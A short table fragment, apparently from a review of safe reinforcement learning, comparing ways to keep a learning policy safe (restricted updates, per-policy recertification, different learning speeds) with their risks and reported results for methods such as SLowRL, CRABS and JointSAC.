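| Restrict policy updates | Small steps give the critic time to react | The policy can still drift towards missed dangers | SLowRL had few failures, with a filter that did not learn and updates restricted in rank, not size |
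| Recertify for each policy | The search can find violations before the new policy acts | The model can be wrong and the search can miss violations | CRABS had no violations in four small tasks |
| Use different learning speeds | The faster component can catch up with the slower one | The agent can fail during training | Finished policies had few or no violations in *Joint Synthesis* and JointSAC, neither of which uses a veto |
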